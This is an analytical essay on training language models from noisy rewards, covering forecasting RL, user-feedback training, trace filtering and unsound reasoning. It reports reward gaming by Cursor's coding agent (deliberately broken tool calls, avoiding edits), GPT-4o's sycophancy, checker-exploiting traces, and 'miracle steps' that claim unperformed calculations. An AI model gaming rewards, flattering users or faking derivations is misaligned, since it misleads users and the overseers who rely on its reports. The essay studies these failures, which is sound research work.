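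Bad reasoning also often gets the right answer to yes/no questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, where a lucky guess is much less likely. Language models turned 248,321 news articles into 52,183 training questions. The model being trained gave an answer and a probability, and its reward was a version of the Brier score plus one point for a correct answer.

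Under the Brier part alone, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding the extra point for a correct answer raises the guess's expected reward to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so reporting confidence honestly still earns the highest expected reward. Rewarding correct answers alone badly harmed calibration.

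On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the untrained 120-billion-parameter model in the table. Its calibration also improved on factual and science questions unrelated to forecasting.

In these experiments, the developers chose the news that the model read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) instead let the model run its own searches while training on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and the number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The paper reports that the model beat four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 0.254, but on the usual scale that is slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which replays old prediction-market questions, all 12 models did worse than the market prices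 of the time.

Profit is an even noisier measure. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet against the market on each of the 1,265 test questions in their 2025 study. An average of seven runs of their trained model made $52 from stakes of $433. OpenAI's o1 made $39, and the untrained model also made a profit. If the questions were independent, luck would typically move such a total by about $14. Luck could therefore explain the $13 difference between the trained model and o1, unless the two nearly always made the same bets.

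Stock returns raise similar difficulties. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), training on realised returns raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 24.0 to 47.0. A larger trained model scored 54.7, compared with 52.4 for the best frontier model. But the 396 test tasks covered only three periods, and stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the tasks provide less evidence than 396 independent ones would. Untrained models predicted much smaller price moves than occurred, which the paper presents as a weakness, but a good forecaster should do this to some extent. If a share is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%, the best forecast of its return is zero.

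### Keeping the answer out of the question

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so most of these experiments use events that have already happened. A model trained this way can be rewarded for finding the answer instead of forecasting it.

Developers use events from after the model's pretraining data ends and restrict what it can read by date. Search engines are unreliable for this, because publishers update old articles and later events affect the search rankings. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of the news and stopped a month before each question resolved. More than 40% of the questions that had passed their earlier checks still contained the answer outright, so they had another model rewrite these and used a text search to remove any that still gave it away. When they skipped the rewriting and removal, training made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps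 because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

Using only resolved questions can also leak information. Suppose somebody collects questions in July that ask whether something will happen by December. Any that have already resolved must be "yes", because a "no" can't resolve until December. For their 2025 test, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose original closing date had passed. They also used each training question only once, in date order, because a second pass let the model memorise the outcomes.

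Questions about events that haven't resolved yet avoid most of this, but training has to wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent for eight consecutive days, rewarding it only after events resolved. The agent's forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions improved, but a method like this is practical mainly for events that resolve within days.

### Learning from users

Products produce results much faster than world events do. Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, suggests edits that a programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

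0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only if the chance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those they saw. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The gain was mostly fewer interruptions, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the model wrote better code.

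It can also be hard to tell whether a user accepted something. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they were still reading the suggestion or had stopped to answer the phone.

Cursor later used rewards from users to train Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company can release an updated version every five hours. In a test against the previous version, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are closer to success than whether a user pressed Tab, although a user may keep a faulty edit because nobody has found the fault yet.

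The model also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. The developers had been discarding attempts that contained invalid tool calls, so the model could avoid a penalty on a hard task by making a broken call, and training made such calls more common. The developers fixed this by counting those attempts as failures. The model also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Edits became rarer until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

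*OpenClaw-RL*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), collects such signals from whatever follows each action, such as a user's reply, a test result or an error message. A judging model reads the action and what followed, then votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward. If a reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a hint. The system then compares the probabilities the model gives each token with and without the hint, and trains the model towards the probabilities it gives with the hint.

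Their experiment with personal agents used simulated users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The model met their preferences after an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.1 for GRPO alone. The teaching assistant judged detail by length and rejected grading under 100 tokens, while the teacher looked for phrases like "well done!". A long, friendly but mistaken assessment would have satisfied both. The experiment shows that a model can quickly learn what users like, but it doesn't measure whether the homework or the grading was right.

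Satisfaction also depends on the task and the person. Suppose a new support agent solves 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, while the old agent solves 85% and 40%. If 80% of the new agent's requests are hard but only 20% of the old agent's are, the new agent solves 58% overall and the old one 76%. The new agent looks much worse even though it is better at both kinds of request.

The same confounding affects how much credit each reply gets. If beginners keep nearly every edit and experts reject many, and the model writes longer explanations for beginners, a raw reward will favour long explanations whether or not they help. It will also penalise the model whenever an expert rejects an edit, even if the edit was better than most that experts see.

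### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are informative, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the new reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, including some to memory, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings alone contributed.

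The same preference affected the tests before release. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

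Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the harm from encouraging an impulsive decision may take weeks to appear and may never show up in OpenAI's data. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". More ratings would not have helped, because satisfaction was the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user tests look good.

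### Reducing the effect of luck

The simplest remedy is to collect many results for each type of decision, which takes time and often money or patient users. Pooling results across decisions can reduce how many are needed. *AlphaSchema* (2026), a system that uses language models to search for trading strategies, treats the result of one simulated trading run as the strategy's average quality plus noise. It learns from features that recur across strategies instead of running every strategy many times. This works if a feature has a similar effect wherever it appears, but can mislead otherwise.

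Comparing attempts on the same task removes much of the noise. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.7, and a developer wants to show that a forecaster that always predicts 0.7 beats one that always predicts 0.6, with the same significance and power as before. The developer needs about 3,300 events for each forecaster if they forecast different events, but about 660 if they forecast the same ones. GRPO benefits in the same way when it compares forecasts of the same event.

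All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so luck affects them all. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, the lowest forecast in the group gets the highest advantage. Sampling a hundred forecasts instead of eight won't correct that, so the only remedy is to train on more events. The problem is harder for agents that act, because a company can't send eight different replies to one customer to see which works. It can simulate the customer, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the user is the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate.

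When a task can't be repeated, the success rate on similar requests can replace the group's average as the baseline, so that a success on a hard request still counts for more than one on an easy request. This requires past data on comparable tasks and users, and the baseline can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. It should also use only information from before the model acts. If it used conversation length, for example, a model whose confusing replies made conversations longer would get a baseline that is easier to beat. Randomly assigning users to two versions of the model removes confounding from the comparison, but some users get the worse version, and the comparison doesn't show which replies made the difference.

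Intermediate measurements can shorten the wait. A forecast can be compared with the market price, which is available immediately and is less noisy than a single result. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, first tested how much the noise matters, using maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it at random with 100 or 0, so an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. In one run the model learned almost as well as with the true answers, but in another it did little better than a model rewarded only for format.

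Levy then used Polymarket prices as the target for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was closer to those prices after training than Claude Sonnet 3.5 was. This comparison measures agreement with the market, not success at predicting events, and a model trained to match the market can't learn where the market is wrong. That limitation is probably acceptable for now, because markets still beat the models in *Forecast-Dojo*.

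For longer tasks, a judging model can score each step as it happens. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) suggests using rubrics to give forecasting agents feedback before the event resolves. In *OpenClaw-RL*, adding step scores to the outcome reward raised a tool-using agent's score from 0.19 to 0.25 and a graphical-interface agent's score from 0.31 to 0.33. Wang and colleagues note that running the judge takes extra computing resources. An early measurement can also be biased, as the thumbs-up was, so developers should keep collecting some of the late results and check that the early measurements still agree with them.

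## Choosing traces for fine-tuning

A developer who trains on live attempts can correct a bad reward partway through, as Cursor did with its coding agent. Someone building a fixed set of traces for fine-tuning has to choose them in advance, and other people may train on the set long afterwards. The builder decides whose traces to use, whether the model writing them may see the answer, and what to do with failed attempts. Builders usually keep only traces that end in a correct answer. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this rule discards useful traces and keeps some harmful ones.

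### Training on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested the rule directly. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempted 3,000 maths problems 16 times each. A program compared the answers with the key and sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on each set separately. The table gives pass@1, averaged over five maths benchmarks:

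| Model | Before training | Trained on correct traces | Trained on incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these runs and a second set that used a different training loss, training on incorrect traces gave 94.7% of the improvement from training on correct ones. The pattern was the same for science questions and for traces from a different family of models. The gap was widest for Llama, whose gain was about a fifth smaller with incorrect traces in the runs above, but only about a twentieth smaller with the other loss.

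Yu and colleagues explain this with their behavioural hypothesis, that long traces mainly teach a model to work through a problem step by step using what it already knows, and that one wrong fact does little to interfere with that learning. In one of their examples, the task is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × ... × 2008/2004. Both the correct and the incorrect trace use the fact that nearly everything cancels, but the incorrect one starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. A model that imitates either trace gets practice in spotting the cancellation.

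To test the hypothesis, they gave the trained models the training problems again. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, although every answer it had trained on was wrong. Training on correct traces raised it to 36.4%. In another test, two larger models trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. These models improved about as much as when they trained on a random selection of problems, so new facts can't explain most of the gain.

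The pass@16 figures fit this account too. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B could solve 50.5% of the benchmark problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised this only to 57.5%, and training on incorrect ones to 56.1%, while pass@1 nearly quadrupled. The model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces were nearly right, so the finding applies to small slips in otherwise good reasoning and may not hold for reasoning with serious errors. They also didn't match the two sets by problem. A problem that Qwen3-4B solved in 15 of 16 attempts added 15 traces to the correct set and one to the incorrect set, so the incorrect set leaned towards harder problems. It was also 16% larger. Either difference could have offset some of the harm from the errors.

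Near misses help most when correct traces are scarce. With only 512 correct traces, adding five incorrect traces for each correct one raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%, and the gain shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

Other researchers had already argued that the form of a trace matters more than its content, though they meant different things by form. According to Yu and colleagues, Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) compared changes to structure with changes to content and concluded that structure was crucial. Chandra and colleagues (2025) emphasized the distribution of the training text, which is roughly what kinds of text it contains and how often. Feng and colleagues (2025) found that making traces longer, or adding more steps that review earlier work, made models worse, so a builder can't improve a model just by padding traces with "wait" and "let me check".

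### Where filtering mattered

One of the clearest results in favour of filtering comes from poker. Programs called solvers can find near-optimal actions, but they don't explain them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, had an 8-billion-parameter model write eight explanations of the solver's choice in each situation, and kept at most two of them for training. They scored each explanation by

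Δ = log(probability of the solver's action with the explanation) − log(probability without it)

where both probabilities come from the model being trained. If an explanation raises the model's probability of folding from 0.4 to 0.6, Δ is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Explanations with a Δ of zero or less are discarded.

In a simplified poker game, choosing explanations by this score worked better than choosing them at random. Yang and colleagues also compared LeAct with a method that kept the model's own attempts that came closest to the solver's choices. LeAct's *exploitability*, the amount a perfect opponent could win against its strategy, was 0.16, compared with 0.44 for the other method. But LeAct trained the model to output the solver's action, while the other method used the model's own. When the researchers swapped these targets, exploitability rose to 1.06 for LeAct and 1.03 for the other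 method. LeAct's filter therefore helped a great deal, but only when the model was trained to output the solver's action.

LeAct doesn't contradict Yu and colleagues. All eight explanations argue for the solver's own action, so a filter for correct answers would have rejected none of them. The good explanations differed from the bad ones in helping the model find the action.

The idea that wrong traces are nearly as good as correct ones is harder to support for agents. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) compared command-line trajectories that passed validation code written for each task with trajectories that GPT-5.1 judged successful without running anything. A 32-billion-parameter coding model did better after training on the code-validated trajectories, whether the set had 1,000 trajectories or 8,000, and the advantage was clearest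 in sets of up to 4,000. The experiment didn't include training on unfiltered trajectories, so it doesn't show whether the GPT-5.1 judge was any better than no filter.

Failed agent trajectories may also be worse teaching material than failed maths traces, because their errors can be more than small slips in otherwise good work. For example, an agent may spend 60 turns in the wrong file, or stop early and announce that it has finished. Yu and colleagues didn't train on such trajectories, so their result is not a reason to stop running tests.

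Running tests requires a working copy of the software for every task, so some developers train judges to replace the tests. *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports that training raised a judge's accuracy from 57% to 78% at telling successful coding trajectories from failed ones. That is a big improvement, but probably not enough to select data on hard tasks, where a judge's passes are least reliable. If the agent succeeds at a fifth of its attempts and the judge correctly labels 78% of successes and 78% of failures, more than half of the trajectories the judge keeps are failures.

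These judges also depend on tests for their own training. For *Dockerless* (2026), a teacher model explored each repository and gave a verdict on a patch, and the pipeline kept the exploration if the verdict matched the test result. *Dockerless* argues that this teaches the judge to reason its way to a verdict instead of learning from lucky matches. But the verdict is a yes or a no, so lucky guesses can pass this filter even more easily than with STaR's five-option questions.

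### Traces written by a model that knew the answer

When a model can't solve a problem, a builder may show it the answer, as STaR did. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this does in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 maths problems, first seeing only the problem, and separately seeing the correct answer as well, with a request for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only the traces with correct answers from each condition and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

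On MATH-500, the copy trained on the first set scored 95.1%, about the same as the untrained model's 95.2%. The copy trained on the second set scored 78.9%, 16.2 points below the first copy, even though every trace it was trained on was correct. There was no drop on the easiest MATH-500 problems, but the drop on AIME problems was 27.2 points.

Lee and colleagues think that a model given the answer tends to state it early and then justify it, while a model without the answer has to search for it. Training on the justifications teaches a model to write as though it already had the answer, which doesn't help it solve new problems. Several measurements fit this explanation. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the traces written with the answer, and in 26.6% of those written without it. (Some early appearances are probably accidental, since an answer such as 2 can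 turn up anywhere.) The model trained on the justifications also produced no answer within the limit on 7.4% of the test problems, compared with 0.4% for the other copy.

To test the explanation, they changed the traces and trained the model again:

| Traces used for training | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Writer didn't see the answer | 95.1% |
| The same traces, cut to the length of those written with the answer | 95.0% |
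| Writer saw the answer and was told to reason towards it | 78.9% |
| Only the 497 of these that state the answer later or not at all | 86.2% |
| Only the 438 that state it in the first fifth | 64.2% |
| Those 438 with the first answer-stating line removed | 88.8% |
| Writer saw the answer but was told to derive it first | 90.7% |
| Writer saw the answer with one of two neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

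Removing one line is the most convincing of these tests. It typically cut about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the trace, and raised the score by 24.6 points. The choice of problems doesn't explain the difference between the early and late groups, because traces written without the answer for the same two groups of problems led to scores of 94.0% and 94.8%. The early and late groups' scores each come from a single training run, but the late group was still 13 and 18 points ahead in two repeats.

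Telling the model to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 points lost, or 73%, though the paper describes this as about two-thirds. The neutral instructions, which didn't ask for reasoning towards the answer, did even better. So most of the loss came from asking the model to argue for a known answer, and only about a point came from showing it the answer. When the model can solve the problem unaided, the simplest course is not to show it the answer.

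Using hints only for the problems that the model had failed was less harmful, but adding the hinted traces still lowered the score from 95.2% to 91.2%, even though they covered new and harder problems.

A builder can check for this problem before training, using only a few generated traces per model. Lee and colleagues measured how much more often each of eight models stated the answer early when shown it. This difference had a correlation of 0.96 with the later loss. For a model from Nvidia, it predicted a loss of 17.4 points, and the actual loss was 17.6. Eight models is a small sample, and the researchers had to exclude a ninth because its training collapsed under both conditions.

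The paper also reports that the damage disappears on multiple-choice questions, and suggests this is because they need little derivation. This conclusion seems too strong, because the models were trained on maths traces and only tested on multiple-choice questions. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, trained small models on traces for multiple-choice questions. Always giving the model writing the traces the answer and asking it to explain made the resulting models worse.

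### Whose traces to imitate

The strongest available model's reasoning may not be the easiest for another model to learn from. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples from coding sessions by Anthropic's Fable 5. A second copy was trained on the same answers, but with new reasoning written by another Qwen model that had been shown those answers. The second copy did better on two sets of short programming problems, scoring 68.3% against 64.6% on one and 59.5% against 52.4% on the other. Wang suspects that reasoning in the Qwen family's style was easier for the model to learn.

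The writer was given the answers, so this looks like a counterexample to Lee and colleagues. But Wang had first trained the writer on 10,000 genuine Qwen traces, so that it would produce the kind of reasoning that comes before an answer. How the writer uses the answers seems to matter more than whether it is given them. Another method of writing reasoning for known answers often just restated them. When both methods were applied to the same answers from an OpenAI model, the student trained with that method scored 3.7% and 6.6%, while the one trained with Wang's scored 59.2% and 60.1%.

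Wang's advantage over Fable 5's own reasoning is less certain, because each score comes from one training run and the paper advertises a service that sells access to such traces. On the first set of problems, the score of the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and recovered to 64.6% as training continued, so a final difference of 3.7 points means little. The lead on the second set is better evidence because it held at all five checkpoints. Family style alone wasn't enough, since a student trained on the reasoning and answers of a much larger Qwen model scored only 47.0% and 24.6% on the two sets.

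The best length for a trace also depends on the student and the task. With the standard training loss, Yu and colleagues got better maths results from traces averaging about 9,000 tokens than from ones averaging about 1,300. Goncharov and colleagues found that models with 3 to 4 billion parameters did better on multiple-choice questions when trained on fairly short traces, and they chose to keep the first 8,192 characters of each. It takes little effort to train a small model on a sample of each length before building the whole set.

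Builders may need fewer distinct problems than they expect. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, training on 128 attempts at each of 500 maths problems produced about the same accuracy as training on four attempts at each of 16,000 problems. This makes sense if long traces mainly teach a way of working. The result is less likely to hold for agents, which also have to learn about different tools and environments.

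### Using failed attempts

Besides imitating failed traces directly, a builder can pair each one with a successful trace and train on the contrast, as DPO does. This works well for near misses. Both traces of the cancellation problem contain the same good idea, so raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other roughly cancels out for the shared part, and the wrong starting number is still penalised. Making failed traces less likely without pairing them with successes also penalises the good idea. Even so, Yu and colleagues cite work in which this unpaired training improved pass@k by leading the model to explore more.

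A failed attempt can also become an example of correction. Goncharov and colleagues showed the teacher the right answer only when its own trace had failed, and asked it to update its reasoning. This produced no clear gain: average accuracy went from 51.6% to 52.5% with one limit on thinking length, and from 52.8% to 52.7% with another. The corrected traces carry the same risk as STaR's hints, because the teacher revises its argument to fit an answer it already knows. Another option is to put the failed trace in the student's input and train the student to write only the correction, so that it practises finding the error but isn't trained to reproduce it.

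*Hindsight relabelling* keeps the agent's actions and changes the task. In an example from *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a simulated house has to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It puts a mug in the fridge and never completes the task. A second model reads the trajectory, lists the goals the agent did achieve, and relabels the attempt as a success at "put a mug in a fridge". The pipeline cuts the trajectory at the point where the agent reached the new goal.

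The second model also marks which actions were relevant to the new goal, and the student doesn't train on the others. To stop easy goals from dominating, the pipeline samples each example with a weight of

w = (n/T)^α × n

where n is the number of relevant actions, T is the total number of actions, and α is a constant. With α = 1, a trajectory with 6 relevant actions out of 10 gets 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, and one with 2 out of 2 gets 1 × 2 = 2. The paper reports that adding relabelled attempts to existing training methods improved success rates in this simulated house by 8% to 32%. With a quarter of the original demonstrations, the method beat others that used all of them.

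Relabelling works well for household tasks, where putting a mug in a fridge is a reasonable request. It is less useful for software issues, since a patch that fails to fix moto's filter probably does nothing else useful. It could also be dangerous where a policy applies. If an agent refunds a customer without approval, the second model could relabel the attempt as a successful refund, and the violation would become an example to imitate. If the trajectory includes written reasoning, that reasoning will still refer to cooling a cup. The builder has to remove it or have a model rewrite it for the new goal, and the rewriting model will have access to the attempt's outcome.

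### What a dataset record should contain

Someone who downloads a set of traces can check whether the answers are right, but usually can't tell how the builder produced the reasoning. The two sets in Lee and colleagues' experiment would both pass an inspection of their answers. A later user needs at least the following for each trace:

| What to record | Why a later user needs it |
|---|---|
| The task, its source and its version | To remove duplicates and problems that appear in a test |
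| The model that wrote the trace, with its version, settings and terms of use | To judge how well it suits the student, which habits it may pass on, and whether training on it is allowed |
| The full prompt, including any answer, hint, test or reference solution | To find traces written towards a known answer |
| Any later edits, with the original text and goal | To separate what the model wrote from what somebody inserted, cut or relabelled |
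| The number of attempts at the task and the result of each | To estimate how hard the task was for the writer |
| The checker, its version, its verdict and any measured error rates | To repeat the check or replace it with a better one |
| The rule for keeping or discarding traces | To know what is missing from the set |

For the moto trace, the entry under edits should state that a second model wrote the thought about the neighbouring function, using a fact derived from the developers' repair. Without that entry, a later user would assume the thought was the agent's own.

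A trace that was the only success in 16 attempts is more likely to contain a lucky guess than one that was among 15 successes in 16, even if the two read equally well. But the number of attempts is easy to leave out of the final file because discarded attempts aren't saved there.

Lee and colleagues' release is a good example for other releases to follow. It includes the prompts for every condition, the problem identifiers, both sets of traces, and details of how the model generated each trace. It also fixes the versions of the software that their answer checker depends on, because a small change in how that software compares two formulas could change which traces pass. Builders with enough storage should also publish the failed attempts, clearly marked, so that anyone who later finds a fault in the checker can recover the correct work it rejected.

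## Correct results from unsound reasoning

Even a checker that never misjudges a result will pass some unsound reasoning, because unsound reasoning sometimes reaches the right result. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound, and that sound traces succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 450 sound traces and 150 unsound ones succeed, so a quarter of the successes are unsound. Of the 400 failures, 50 (an eighth) are sound.

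If a developer trains on those successes, the next model may write sound traces 75% of the time, the same share as in its training data. At the same success rates, a second round of selection raises the share to 0.675/(0.675 + 0.075) = 90%. Each round triples the ratio of sound to unsound traces, because sound ones succeed three times as often. On these assumptions, selecting traces by outcome gradually removes unsound reasoning without anyone reading it.

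A small number of traces that exploit the checker can reverse this. Let 2% of the initial traces always pass because of some flaw in the checker, and split the rest evenly between sound and unsound. (Exploits earn false passes, so they aren't unsound successes, but selection works the same way on both.)

| Rounds of selection | Sound | Unsound | Exploits the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
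| 1 | 72.5% | 24.2% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 89.5% | Under 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 31 | 48.3% | Under 0.1% | 51.7% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to sound traces by 1/0.9. The ratio starts at 2/49, so it reaches 1 after ln(24.5)/ln(1/0.9) = 30.4 rounds, and exploits outnumber sound traces from the 31st round on. The share of sound traces rises for the first five rounds, so a developer who tracked only that share would see nothing wrong during that time.

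Exploits spread faster when sound work fails more often. If sound traces succeeded 99% of the time, exploits would overtake them after 319 rounds, but at 50% they would do so after only five. Real training doesn't proceed in such regular rounds, and success rates change as the model learns, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

### Unsound successes in mathematics

Researchers often call unsound successes "false positives", although the labels on them are correct. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies them using the work of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards. The model made four attempts at each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways in which bad reasoning had led to right answers, and four people with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions themselves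 and revised the list. They ended up with six types:

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing the right value after a series of invalid steps, with no derivation | 21 |
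| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. Someone who forgets to rule out x = 0 has probably understood the problem, but someone who cancels the sixes hasn't. The rate of unsound successes therefore depends on how strict the reviewers are. When the researchers compared people's verdicts with those of a model judge, people found unsound reasoning in 152 of 403 correct answers from this model (37.7%).

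*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that fits the description of a Miracle Step. A model had to find a distance inside a tetrahedron, write it in the form m√n/p, and add up m, n and p. It used a wrong formula for the volume and put several wrong values in a matrix. It then wrote "After calculating the values" without calculating anything, and gave the correct answer, 104.

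A model that reaches the correct answer through unsound reasoning may have remembered it. The Miracle Steps paper tested this by making its own model answer without any reasoning and collecting the 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems where the model succeeded through other kinds of unsound reasoning. This is consistent with remembering, but the paper describes it as a correlation, and some problems may have answers that are easy to guess.

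Another of their examples shows how fragile an unsound method can be. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undid one of the three operations at a time but counted each as a whole application, so it reversed the process twice instead of six times. Applying the process twice returns any point to its original position, so any even number of reversals gives the right answer. With four applications instead of six, the same method would have given (−7, 3), which is wrong. Changing a number in the problem and rerunning the model can expose such a coincidence without anyone reading the trace.

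Stronger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. The researchers picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. People judged the reasoning unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26, and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates aren't typical, because the questions were chosen as likely to produce unsound reasoning. Some of o4-mini's reasoning was also too brief to check properly, which may have inflated its figure.

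### What these successes do to training

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a 32-billion-parameter model to check correct maths answers from three other models, and it found unsound reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. The share was highest on questions that a model rarely solved. This is to be expected, because when a model seldom reasons soundly about a question, more of its correct answers are lucky.

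They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but throughout training about 30% of its correct answers came from unsound reasoning. This share should have fallen if selection worked as in the simple example. One possible explanation is that as the model improved, it kept getting new, harder questions right through unsound reasoning, and these replaced the cases that training had removed.

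In another run, the researchers gave unsound successes the same reward as failures. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with a clearly higher score on AIME 2024. Ding and colleagues conclude that unsound successes speed up early learning and limit later learning. The early benefit makes sense under GRPO, because treating unsound successes as failures leaves many groups with no successes when sound ones are rare. The size of this benefit is uncertain, since the evidence for it is mostly a comparison of two training curves.

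### Correct medical answers with more errors

Unsound reasoning can also increase when a model imitates a better one. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a stronger model's reasoning about medical exam questions. They tested it by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each of 1,273 questions. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%.

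They also took one trace per question, split it into steps, and asked another model whether each step contained a factual error. The share of steps with errors in the student's traces rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% after, although it was only 17.3% in the stronger model's traces. On the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, the share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A filter for correct answers would have kept all of those traces.

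The traces also became shorter, so the number of errors per trace on those 784 questions rose less steeply, from about 1.8 to 2.3. The increase still matters to anyone who reads the traces or trains another model on them.

Answers could improve while the reasoning got worse because each answer is a choice among four options, and a small change in probability can be enough to change which one the student model picks. Of the 159 questions that the student newly got right, the correct option had already been its second most probable on 123. The student can learn to favour that option without learning every symptom, mechanism and exclusion that the stronger model mentions. It seems to have learned to write such explanations without learning all the facts they need.

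A clinical expert reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written each one, and the error rates fell in the same order. The expert judged 27.4% of the model's steps wrong before training and 40.7% after, compared with 2.4% of the stronger model's. Because the sample was small, the review is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Two other model judges also found more errors after training, but their increases, between 7.7 and 14.3 percentage points, were smaller than the first model judge's.

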